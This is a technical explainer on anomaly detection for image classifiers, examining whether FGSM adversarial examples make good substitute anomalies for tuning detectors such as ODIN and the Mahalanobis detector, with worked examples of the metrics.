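# Tuning anomaly detectors on FGSM adversarial examples, and how adversarial inputs differ from natural out-of-distribution inputs

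## What FGSM does, and why anomaly detectors need tuning

An anomaly detector for a neural network scores each input and flags those that look unlike the network's training data. Most detectors have settings, which engineers usually choose by trying the detector on a tuning set of normal inputs and known anomalies. Anomalies are harder to collect than normal inputs because nobody can list in advance what a deployed system will meet. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) tunes its detector on substitute anomalies, which are normal images perturbed with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step technique for making classifiers fail. This assumes that an image perturbed against a network is a fair stand-in for one that is simply unlike its training data, and researchers disagree about whether it is.

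### Overconfidence and the softmax baseline

An image classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw class scores, or logits, into positive numbers that sum to one. With $K$ classes and logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}.$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest output value, and people often read that value as its confidence. No output stands for "none of these". *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. Without some extra mechanism, the classifier labels the selfie as one of the dishes.

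A classifier's confidence does not reliably drop on inputs unlike its training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that the predicted digit received an average probability of 91%. For typeface characters from a different dataset, the average was 92%. Part of the cause is the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. In a ten-class problem, if one logit is 5 higher than the other nine, which are all equal, its class receives a probability of 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel worried about silent failures, such as a diagnostic model that returns a confident wrong answer when it should call for a doctor.

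*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that overconfidence is built into a large family of networks. A ReLU network, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, divides the input space into finitely many regions. Inside each region, every logit is a linear function of the input, plus a constant. As almost any input is scaled up, it eventually stays in one region, where the logits change at constant rates that differ between classes. The lead of the top logit then grows without limit, so the confidence approaches 100%. The proof needs inputs that can grow forever, and pixel values are bounded, so it does not apply directly to images. It does show that nothing in the architecture lowers confidence as inputs get stranger. The paper contrasts this with radial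 basis function networks, an older design that responds to the distance from stored examples, where confidence provably falls towards an even split between the classes.

A classifier's confidence can help detect anomalies even when it is misleadingly high. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that anomalous inputs often score high but tend to score lower than normal ones. This allows a simple detector that computes the maximum softmax probability and flags the input if it falls below a threshold. They tested it on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, with photographs of scenes as the anomalies. The scenes received 72% confidence on average, but in about 95% of pairs made of one CIFAR-10 image and one scene, the CIFAR-10 image scored higher. The ranking is less reliable when the anomalies resemble the normal data. With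 a part-of-speech tagger for *Wall Street Journal* text and words from weblogs as the anomalies, the figure was 61%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The softmax baseline is a post-hoc detector: it works on a trained classifier without retraining it. Yang and colleagues point out that this matters in production, where retraining can be prohibitively expensive. Many later detectors are also post-hoc but use a more elaborate score.

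### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. A "natural" OOD input is one that nobody has optimized against the classifier, such as a selfie sent to the food classifier or a picture from an unfamiliar camera. Researchers also use the terms anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) find in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that these fields developed separately and differ mostly in their training data and test protocols, and that researchers use the names loosely.

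Two kinds of change can make an input unfamiliar. Semantic shift is a change in what the input shows, such as an object of a class the model never learned. Covariate shift is a change in how known classes look. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes. Its example of semantic shift is a bicycle shown to a system with no bicycle class, and its example of covariate shift is familiar categories seen at night by a system that learned them by day. In Yang and colleagues' notation, covariate shift changes only $P(X)$, the distribution of inputs, while semantic shift changes $P(Y)$, the distribution of labels, and therefore $P(X)$ as well. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift somewhat more strictly, also requiring that the probability of each label given the input stay the same.

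This distinction determines what a detector should do. A classifier should reject a picture of an unknown class, but it should usually still classify a known class under new conditions. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark for OOD detectors, therefore counts a blurry dog as in-distribution, since the right answer is still "dog". Yang and colleagues allow exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a model might do better to refuse anything that departs from its training data. They also list adversarial examples, inputs deliberately altered to cause a mistake, under covariate shift, alongside changes of style and domain, though researchers dispute whether such inputs count as OOD at all.

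OOD inputs are called near if they closely resemble the training data and far if they plainly do not. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues put the object photographs of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in the near group, after removing 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with CIFAR. The far group has handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures and places. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined near sets as differing from the training data only in semantics, and far sets as also having an obvious covariate shift. That rule doesn't work for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes cover so much that little is clearly remote in meaning, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. "Far" there means little more than "easy for existing detectors", so it would be circular to explain a detector's success on such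 a set by saying that the set is far.

### The fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, whereas the usual guess had been that the networks' extreme nonlinearity was the cause. Their argument led to a method that needs much less computation than the optimization procedure earlier work had used to find adversarial examples.

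Let $J(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The loss is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. For a small perturbation $\eta$, the loss is approximately linear in the change:

$$J(\theta, x+\eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i \eta_i g_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y).$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the $i$-th input value. Suppose the attacker may change each value by at most $\epsilon$, the attack size. The terms of the sum do not interact, so the attacker can maximize each one separately: add $\epsilon$ wherever the slope is positive and subtract $\epsilon$ wherever it is negative. The result is

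$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

which raises the linearized loss by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, the most that the limit allows. One backward pass through the network supplies the gradient. Implementations then clip the result to the valid pixel range, a step that Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, write into the definition. The formula throws away the size of each slope and keeps only its sign. An FGSM perturbation therefore covers the whole image, the background as much as the object, and moves nearly every value by the same amount.

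The reason so faint a change can do so much is the number of values. Consider a linear score $w^\top x$ on a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. With three colour channels the image has 3,072 values. Let the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.1, and let the attack size be 8/255 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is eight brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image and hard to see. Moving every value in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by

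$$3072 \times 0.1 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 9.6.$$

If the score feeds a two-class logistic classifier, a shift of that size in the harmful direction can take an answer from 99.2% confident and right (a score of 4.8) to 99.2% confident and wrong (a score of −4.8). The shift is $\epsilon m n$ for $n$ inputs and mean absolute weight $m$, so it grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than $\epsilon$. Random noise doesn't have this effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If every weight in the example has magnitude 0.1 and a coin toss decides the sign of each change, the average shift is zero and the standard deviation is only about 0.17.

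Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST, using an attack size of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. A shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the FGSM examples. A deeper maxout network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Natural anomalies can also produce such confident errors. A control experiment separated the effect of the perturbation's direction from that of its size. Including FGSM examples in the training (adversarial training) reduced the error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random changes of plus or minus $\epsilon$ left it at 86.2%.

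For logistic regression, FGSM is exact, meaning that no other perturbation within the limit does more damage. For a deep network, it is an approximation that treats the network as linear around the image, and that assumption has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly by counting the linear regions along the line from an image to its FGSM version. If the network were linear around the image, the line would stay inside one region. Instead, it crossed many, and the regions were more densely packed along FGSM directions than along random ones. The derivation therefore only partly explains why FGSM works on deep networks, and it doesn't guarantee that the single step finds the worst perturbation within the limit.

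FGSM takes one full-size step, using the gradient at the original image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller signed steps, often from a random starting point, and after each step brings the image back within the allowed distance of the original. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) presents PGD as the more powerful attack.

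### Measuring a detector

A small made-up example shows how the usual measures work. A classifier sees 20 normal images and 4 anomalies. The detector uses the classifier's maximum softmax probability as its score, and a lower score suggests an anomaly. Two of the normal images score 0.50 and 0.72, and the other eighteen score above 0.90. The anomalies score 0.30, 0.45, 0.68 and 0.85.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random anomaly gets a more anomalous score than a random normal input. Calculating it doesn't require a threshold. The 4 anomalies and 20 normal images here form 80 pairs. The anomalies at 0.30 and 0.45 score below all 20 normal images, the one at 0.68 scores below 19, and the one at 0.85 scores below 18, so 77 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 96%. A detector that scores inputs at random would be expected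 to get 50%.

A working detector needs a threshold, though, and it is commonly set so that 95% of normal inputs pass. In the example, a threshold of 0.70 lets 19 of the 20 normal inputs pass, and three of the four anomalies fall below it. The share of anomalies caught, 75%, is the TNR at 95% TPR (true negative rate at 95% true positive rate). The share missed, 25%, is the FPR95 (false positive rate at the same point), and the two always add up to 100%. A detector with an AUROC of 96% can therefore miss a quarter of the anomalies. Real results are similar. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) reports an AUROC of 95.3% and an FPR95 of 34.7% for the softmax baseline on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures as the anomalies.

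In this literature "positive" usually means in-distribution, whereas in medicine it means the thing the test looks for. Liang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both use the in-distribution convention, so their false positive is an anomaly that the detector let through. Zhang and colleagues call the OOD samples positive in their benchmark, so their FPR at 95% TPR is the share of normal inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the anomalies. In the example above, catching at least 95% of four anomalies means catching all four. That takes a threshold just over 0.85, which also flags two normal images, for a rate of 10%. The same scores therefore give an "FPR95" of 25% when normal inputs are positive and 10% when anomalies are, so figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same convention. AUROC is the same either way, as Hendrycks and Gimpel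 showed.

### The threshold and the other settings

Setting the threshold at 0.70 required only the scores of the normal images. The same is true of any threshold chosen to let through a fixed share of normal inputs. The softmax baseline can therefore be tuned without anomalies, since the threshold is its only setting.

Other detectors have further settings that change the score itself, and these are harder to choose. For example, the detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) takes the features that the network computes just before its final layer, and measures the distance from a test image to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training images. A large distance means an anomaly. Sun and colleagues set the threshold so that, for instance, 95% of normal data passes, and they correctly say that it does not depend on OOD data.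 But they also had to choose $k$, so they tried ten values between 1 and 5,000 with a separate validation method, and settled on 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100.

We cannot choose $k$ from normal data in the same way. For any $k$, some threshold lets 95% of normal images pass, so every value of $k$ looks equally good on normal images. The values differ in how many anomalies the threshold rejects, and measuring that requires some anomalies or inputs that behave like them.

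Many detectors need tuning, and some have more settings to tune than others. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading post-hoc detectors. Three of them, including the nearest-neighbour method, have one setting each. The other two reshape the network's internal activations with piecewise linear functions, and have three and seven settings. More settings let a detector fit real anomalies more closely, but also the quirks of the examples used to tune it. One way around this is to choose the settings using in-distribution data alone. Yang and colleagues describe a variant of Liang and colleagues' detector, ODIN, that does this, but it needs a specially trained classifier and so is no longer post-hoc.

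For years, the standard practice was to tune a detector on images from the same OOD datasets used to test it. Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each dataset, tried 210 combinations of ODIN's two settings on them, and reported results on the rest. Zhang and colleagues regard this practice as a source of overoptimistic results, and their benchmark supplies a separate tuning set. For the CIFAR classifiers, this set contains 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 categories absent from the test data. This is fairer, but the tuning images still share a source with some of the test anomalies, because other Tiny ImageNet categories make up part of the near-OOD test.

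Researchers disagree about how much the choice of tuning examples matters. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of OOD images appeared not to matter for ODIN. Mondal and colleagues tuned several newer detectors on one OOD dataset after another and found that performance could vary enough to change the detectors' ranking. The later result covers more methods and is the safer guide, at least for detectors other than ODIN. It also means that having some real anomalies to tune on is not enough if they are the wrong ones.

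Outside a benchmark, there may be no OOD data for tuning a detector. Mondal and colleagues note that realistic OOD data can be costly, sensitive or impossible to collect, and that what counts as OOD depends on both the model and the field of use. A team with a trained classifier and only normal data therefore has to get contrasting examples another way. It could generate random noise, retrain the network without some of its known classes and treat those as OOD, or perturb the normal images it already has.

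## The case for FGSM examples as tuning data

The idea of tuning a detector on FGSM images came out of work on a detector called ODIN. Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's settings using real OOD images. Lee and colleagues then built a detector with more settings than ODIN and wanted to choose those settings without real OOD images. Their detector borrows a gradient step from ODIN that is easy to mistake for FGSM but serves a different purpose.

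### ODIN

ODIN starts from the maximum softmax probability and adjusts it in two ways. One is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the softmax:

$$S_k(x;T) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}.$$

With $T=1$ this is the ordinary softmax. A larger $T$ flattens the probabilities of every input, normal or not, but it can also change which input has the higher top probability. For example, a classifier with the classes dog, cat and truck might give a normal photograph of a dog logits of 10, 8 and 0, and an anomaly logits of 5, 2 and 2. At $T=1$ the dog's top probability is 88% and the anomaly's is 91%, so the softmax baseline wrongly ranks the anomaly as more normal. At $T=10$ the probabilities are 46% and 40%, which ranks the two correctly.

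At $T=1$ the result depends mostly on how far the top logit leads its closest rivals. That lead is only 2 for the dog, because cat comes close, and 3 for the anomaly. At high temperatures the result depends on the average lead over all the other logits, which is 6 for the dog and 3 for the anomaly. Liang and colleagues derived this from a Taylor expansion, which shows that for large $T$ the score ranks inputs roughly by

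$$U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T},$$

where $U_1$ is the average lead of the top logit and $U_2$ is the average squared lead. They tested DenseNet, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and found that $U_1$ tended to be larger for normal images than for anomalies. Normal images also had a larger $U_2$ than anomalies with the same $U_1$, and this counts against them. The likely reason is that a dog looks much like a cat and nothing like a truck, so the lower logits spread out. Raising $T$ shrinks the $U_2$ term. The benefit levelled off above about $T=100$.

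ODIN's other adjustment, input preprocessing, nudges each image before scoring it:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon_{\text{pre}} \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T)\big).$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the class that the network predicts and $\epsilon_{\text{pre}}$ is the preprocessing size. The step makes the network more confident about every image, but it helps because confidence rises more for normal images than for anomalies. To a first approximation, the logarithm of the score rises by $\epsilon_{\text{pre}}$ times the sum of the absolute slopes, and Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for a normal image than for an anomaly with the same softmax score. Too large a step makes detection worse, probably because the linear approximation becomes inaccurate. Liang and colleagues tried sizes from 0 to 0.004. If the pixel scale runs from 0 to 1, as it does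 for the noise images in their tests, the largest is about one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

The two adjustments together cut the share of anomalies missed from the baseline's 34.7% to 4.3% when a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 was tested with cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures as the anomalies. They helped much less when the anomalies resembled the training data. When Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as anomalies, the share missed fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

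### Two uses of the gradient's sign

FGSM and ODIN's preprocessing both move every pixel value by a fixed amount, in a direction that depends on the sign of a gradient. Liang and colleagues based the preprocessing on FGSM but reversed its aim. When the classifier labels an image correctly and $T=1$, the two steps point in exactly opposite directions, with FGSM lowering the probability of the correct class and preprocessing raising it.

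| | Making a surrogate anomaly | Preprocessing an input |
|---|---|---|
| When it happens | During tuning | Every time the detector scores an input |
| What the step raises | The classifier's loss on the correct label | The detector's score for normality |
| Label required | The correct one | None |
| Size | The attack size | The preprocessing size |
| What it is for | Giving the tuning set some negatives | Widening the gap between normal inputs and anomalies |

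An engineer who tunes a detector on FGSM examples may perturb the same image twice. FGSM first turns a normal image into a surrogate anomaly. The detector's preprocessing then shifts the surrogate slightly back towards normality before scoring, as it does with every input. The engineer sets the attack size when building the tuning set, then uses that set to help choose the preprocessing size, which is a setting of the detector.

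### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee and colleagues replaced the softmax score with a distance computed from the network's features, the numbers it computes before its final output. Training shapes the softmax output to separate the known classes, so an anomaly far from every boundary between classes can still get a high confidence score. The researchers expected anomalies to show up more clearly in the features.

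At the layer just before the output, the detector needs an average and a measure of spread. For each class $c$, it averages the features $f(x)$ of the $N_c$ training images to get a class mean $\hat\mu_c$. It then computes a single covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ for all $N$ training images, which describes how far images typically stray from their class mean, and in which directions:

$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top.$$

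The score of a new image is its negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big).$$

The score is never positive, and an image looks more normal the closer its score is to zero. The inverse covariance rescales each direction by how much normal images vary along it. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 within each class. An image 2 units from the nearest mean along the first feature has a squared distance of $(2/2)^2 = 1$, which is typical of normal images. An image 2 units away along the second has a squared distance of $(2/0.5)^2 = 16$, even though its Euclidean distance is the same.

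Lee and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for using class means and a shared covariance. If each class's features are Gaussian and all classes share one covariance, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities that are a softmax of linear functions of the features. A softmax classifier's last layer has the same form, so the network might have learned Gaussian features, though other distributions can produce the same softmax. Lee and colleagues also classified test images by the nearest class mean and compared the accuracy with the network's own. The distance rule scored 94.1% against the softmax's 93.6% for a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10, and 74.0% against 77.6% for a DenseNet on CIFAR-100. These results are good evidence that the means and covariance keep most of the information the network uses to tell classes apart. They are weaker evidence about anomalies, which fall in the tails of the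 distribution, where a Gaussian could fit badly without much effect on accuracy.

Two additions turn the distance into the full detector. The first is preprocessing in the style of ODIN, with the distance score in place of the softmax:

$$\hat{x} = x + \epsilon_{\text{pre}} \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x M(x)\big).$$

The other is a combination of layers. The detector repeats the whole calculation at the end of each block of the network, after averaging every feature channel over the image. Each layer $\ell$ has its own means, covariance, preprocessing step and score $M_\ell$, and the final score is a weighted sum:

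$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x).$$

Lee and colleagues added the earlier layers because these often separated anomalies better than the last layer. This was true for two sets of natural images and for DeepFool, an adversarial attack. The weights $\alpha_\ell$ let the detector draw mainly on the useful layers and very little on the rest.

The means and covariances require only the training data, but setting the weights and the preprocessing size requires examples of anomalies. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet with house numbers as the anomalies, the plain distance at the last layer caught 54.5% of them at the usual threshold. The full detector caught 96.4% after Lee and colleagues tuned it on house numbers. Most of its advantage over the plain distance therefore comes from the parts that need tuning.

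### How the FGSM recipe works

Lee and colleagues' way of choosing the weights and the preprocessing size without real anomalies goes roughly as follows:

1. Set aside some normal images that the classifier did not train on.
2. Make an FGSM version of each one, using its correct label. Treat the originals as positives and the FGSM versions as negatives.
3. Pick a candidate preprocessing size. Preprocess all the images with it, and compute the score $M_\ell$ of each image at every layer.
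4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from these scores whether an image is an original. Its coefficients are the layer weights $\alpha_\ell$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each candidate size, and keep the size that works best on images left out of the fitting.

In step 4, the regression models the probability that an image is normal as

$$P(\text{normal} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-b - \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)\big)},$$

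where $b$ is a constant. If the scores at one layer differ sharply between originals and FGSM versions, that layer gets a large weight, and a layer where they look the same gets a weight near zero. Anyone who uses the recipe is assuming that the layers which expose an FGSM image will also expose a real anomaly.

Lee and colleagues considered eleven preprocessing sizes between 0 and 0.2, most of them below 0.01, and chose among them by nested cross-validation. An inner round fits the weights on part of the tuning set and compares the sizes on another part. An outer round then tests the chosen combination of size and weights on images not used to choose it. This guards against a combination looking good by luck, which could happen with so many to choose from.

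For detecting attacks, they drew the tuning images from a random 10% of the test set and added a third kind of example, normal images with random noise. This followed Ma, Li and colleagues in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018), who perturbed each noisy image by the same amount as its adversarial counterpart and labelled it as harmless. They reasoned that networks ought to tolerate random noise, so a detector should not flag it. The label also fits the convention that a degraded image keeps its original class. Including the noisy images prevents a detector from separating adversarial from normal images by flagging any altered image.

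The FGSM images are fairly crude. The average attack size was 0.21 for DenseNet and 0.25 for ResNet, on a pixel scale that Lee and colleagues do not state. If that scale runs from 0 to 1, 0.25 is 64 brightness levels, and the change would be easy to see. If they standardized the pixel values first, as is common, the change was several times smaller. The perturbation reduced the ResNet's accuracy from 93.7% to 24.0% on CIFAR-10, but only from 96.7% to 49.3% on the house numbers of SVHN. The ResNet still classified about half of the SVHN images correctly, so an FGSM example does not always fool the classifier.

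### The reasons for using FGSM examples

Lee and colleagues' first reason for tuning on FGSM examples was that real anomalies are often unavailable in advance. A team with a trained classifier can make FGSM examples from labelled normal images with one backward pass per image, without a second dataset or a guess about what inputs the system will receive.

A second reason to tune on FGSM examples is that tuning and testing on the same OOD dataset inflates the results. Macêdo argues in the doctoral thesis *Towards Robust Deep Learning using Entropic Losses* (2022) that a deployed system will probably encounter other kinds of anomaly and could perform much worse than the published figure. FGSM images avoid this problem because they are not drawn from any of the test anomalies.

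Using a separate set of real OOD images, like the one in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, also avoids this problem. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses such a set, but a team that has only normal data can't.

There are also theoretical reasons to think that an FGSM image resembles an anomaly. The usual rationale, which Mondal and colleagues describe, is that a perturbed image has a lower likelihood under the training distribution than the original image. Ma and colleagues give a geometric version, in which natural images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, something like a thin curved surface. An attack can change every pixel value freely, so it is very likely to push an image off this surface, though not far. A natural anomaly also lies off the training images' surface. Both arguments make it plausible that a detector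 should flag both kinds of input. But they give no reason to think that the two leave the surface in the same direction, as they must if layer weights chosen on one are to work on the other.

Lee and colleagues similarly treat OOD inputs and attacks as two ways for a sample to end up far from the training distribution, one statistical and one adversarial, and propose a single score for both. If one score can separate both from normal inputs, it is reasonable to hope that the same settings will suit both.

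Random noise can also stand in for real anomalies. Mondal and colleagues list Gaussian noise images as the other established baseline, and noise is even easier to make than an FGSM example. But an FGSM image stays close to the normal data, so a detector needs a tighter boundary to reject it. On one toy problem in *phepy* (2025), which provides visual tests for OOD detectors, nothing kept the synthetic anomalies from overlapping with the normal inputs, and the resulting detector failed to tell them apart. *phepy* presents FGSM as a more targeted way to generate synthetic anomalies.

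### Do detectors tuned on FGSM find other attacks?

If a detector tuned on FGSM could find only FGSM images, there would be little hope of it finding natural anomalies. Ma and colleagues had already run a test of this kind before Lee and colleagues did. Their detector uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), an estimate of how many dimensions the data seems to fill around a point. For an image whose $k$ nearest neighbours at some layer lie at distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$, the estimate is

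$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\big(r_k / r_i\big)}.$$

When the neighbours are all about equally far away, as tends to happen in many dimensions, the logarithms are close to zero and the estimate is large. Adversarial images got higher estimates than normal or noisy ones, especially in the deeper layers. A logistic regression then combines the estimates from the layers, as in Lee and colleagues' detector.

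Ma and colleagues trained this detector on CIFAR-10 images perturbed with the fast gradient method, the family that includes FGSM, and tested it on four more elaborate attacks. Its AUROC ranged from 82.3% to 93.3%, compared with 82.5% to 99.8% when it was trained on each attack directly. The detector therefore did somewhat worse on attacks it hadn't been trained on, but it still worked on all four.

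Another detector in the same experiment runs the classifier 50 times, randomly switching off half of the units in the affected layers, and measures how much the answers vary. When trained on the fast gradient method, it had an AUROC of 2.65% against an iterative attack called BIM-b, which means it put nearly every pair of images in the wrong order. When Ma and colleagues trained it on BIM-b instead, its AUROC was 97.32%. The two figures add up to almost exactly 100%.

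This happens because the detector has only one score, so the logistic regression can affect the ranking only by deciding whether a high or low score means "attack". Most attacks leave an image near a boundary between classes, where the answers vary a lot, so the regression learned to flag high variation. BIM-b runs for 50 steps and moves the image far past the boundary, where the answers vary even less than for normal images. Tuning on a surrogate can therefore make a detector look for the opposite of the real signal.

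For the same reason, successful transfers by single-score detectors are weak evidence that FGSM is a good surrogate. If the direction of the score is right, such a detector ranks images exactly as it would after training on the attack itself. LID and the Mahalanobis detector have a weight for every layer, so more can go wrong in tuning and their results are more informative.

Lee and colleagues tested their detector on three attacks besides FGSM. BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats FGSM in small steps within a limit, much as PGD does. DeepFool uses geometry to look for the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong. CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, solves an optimization problem that balances the size of the change against its effect, and is much slower than FGSM. The results below are AUROC percentages for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Figures in parentheses are for detectors tuned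 on the same attack they were tested on. KD+PU is an older detector that combines the density of training images around the input with the maximum softmax probability.

| Detector | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| KD+PU | 16.16 (82.28) | 76.80 (81.07) | 56.30 (55.93) |
| LID | 95.38 (96.28) | 71.86 (88.51) | 77.53 (82.23) |
| Mahalanobis | 98.91 (99.57) | 78.06 (91.57) | 93.90 (95.84) |

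Training on FGSM instead of CW examples lowered the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on CW by less than two points. This is impressive because CW makes much smaller changes. Its largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.08, against 0.25 for FGSM on the same unstated scale. On DeepFool, the detector's AUROC fell by more than 13 points, and by more than 23 on the ResNet trained on SVHN, from 95.7% to 72.2%. The losses on DenseNet were small, and for CIFAR-10 there was no loss on DeepFool or CW. How well FGSM substituted for another attack thus depended on the network as well as the attack.

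The Mahalanobis detector beat LID in all 18 combinations of network, training dataset and attack not used for tuning. It beat KD+PU in all but one, DeepFool on the SVHN ResNet. KD+PU transferred poorly from FGSM to BIM, as Ma and colleagues had found with BIM-b. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, its AUROC on BIM was 96.8% after tuning on BIM and 3.1% after tuning on FGSM.

Lee and colleagues also made images designed to fool their own detector. They minimized the Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class, producing images that looked like random noise but that the ResNet assigned to that class. The detector separated these from normal CIFAR-10 images better than the softmax baseline, ODIN or LID did. This was a fairly mild test, because the images did not have to look like ordinary photographs.

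These results are fair evidence that FGSM can stand in for other attacks, provided the detector's score responds to them in the same direction. They only indirectly support using FGSM to prepare for natural anomalies. BIM, DeepFool and CW all alter a normal image to mislead the classifier, as FGSM does, but a selfie sent to a food classifier involves no such change. Lee and colleagues tested natural anomalies separately and reported good results for most, with large losses in some cases.

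### Adoption by other researchers

Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2019) gave the recipe its strongest endorsement in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, writing that tuning on adversarial examples produces more realistic estimates than tuning on OOD samples. They therefore considered only results with adversarial tuning for ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, two of the methods they compared against. Their own method, IsoMax, changes the training loss so that the classifier's output depends on distances to learned class prototypes. It scores inputs by the entropy of the output probabilities and has no settings to tune on anomalies.

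Macêdo and colleagues did not test whether the recipe was more realistic. Their AUROC figures for ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector match those Lee and colleagues had already published for FGSM tuning, so they are not independent evidence. The choice also favored IsoMax, because tuning rival detectors without real OOD examples tends to lower their scores, while IsoMax does not use such examples. With FGSM tuning, IsoMax beat ODIN in every comparison, but the Mahalanobis detector still beat IsoMax in most of them.

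Their argument is nevertheless sound, because a detector's test result better predicts how it will handle unfamiliar anomalies if it was tuned without the test anomalies. But this supports any tuning set that excludes the test anomalies, including noise images or a separate OOD dataset. Preferring FGSM examples requires evidence that they lead to better settings.

Macêdo's later thesis repeats that adversarial tuning is more realistic, but adds two reservations. Generating the adversarial examples makes the detector more cumbersome to set up. And although FGSM removes the need for real anomalies, the engineer has to choose the attack size. Suitable values may be known for research datasets but could be hard to find for new data.

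Mondal and colleagues, who include FGSM among the baselines for their own tuning method, raise the same problem. They add that nobody had systematically evaluated these baselines, although researchers had used them for years. *phepy* offers one way to choose the step length. It applies FGSM to a detector that reconstructs its inputs, changing each input to increase the reconstruction error, and then trains a classifier to separate the results from normal data. A constant step length worked well on some problems and badly on others, where it put the boundary around the normal data in the wrong place. *phepy* proposes adjusting the step length during training while checking the detector on normal inputs, for example by requiring that its average confidence on them stay above 0.95. An engineer can apply this rule without any real anomalies, but it only limits the harm to normal inputs and doesn't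 test whether the detector will catch the anomalies that matter.

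## The case that FGSM examples are the wrong stand-in

A detector tuned on FGSM images can find other attacks, but those attacks also work by perturbing normal images. Natural anomalies differ from FGSM images in what they show and how they arise, and either difference could make the tuned settings wrong for detecting them.

### The image still shows its original class

An FGSM image of a dog still shows a dog, though the classifier may now call it a frog. This is a covariate shift, because the image's appearance has changed but its correct label hasn't. A selfie sent to a food classifier is a semantic shift, because its content doesn't belong to any of the classes. An engineer who wants to reject unknown classes but tunes on FGSM images is therefore tuning on the wrong kind of shift.

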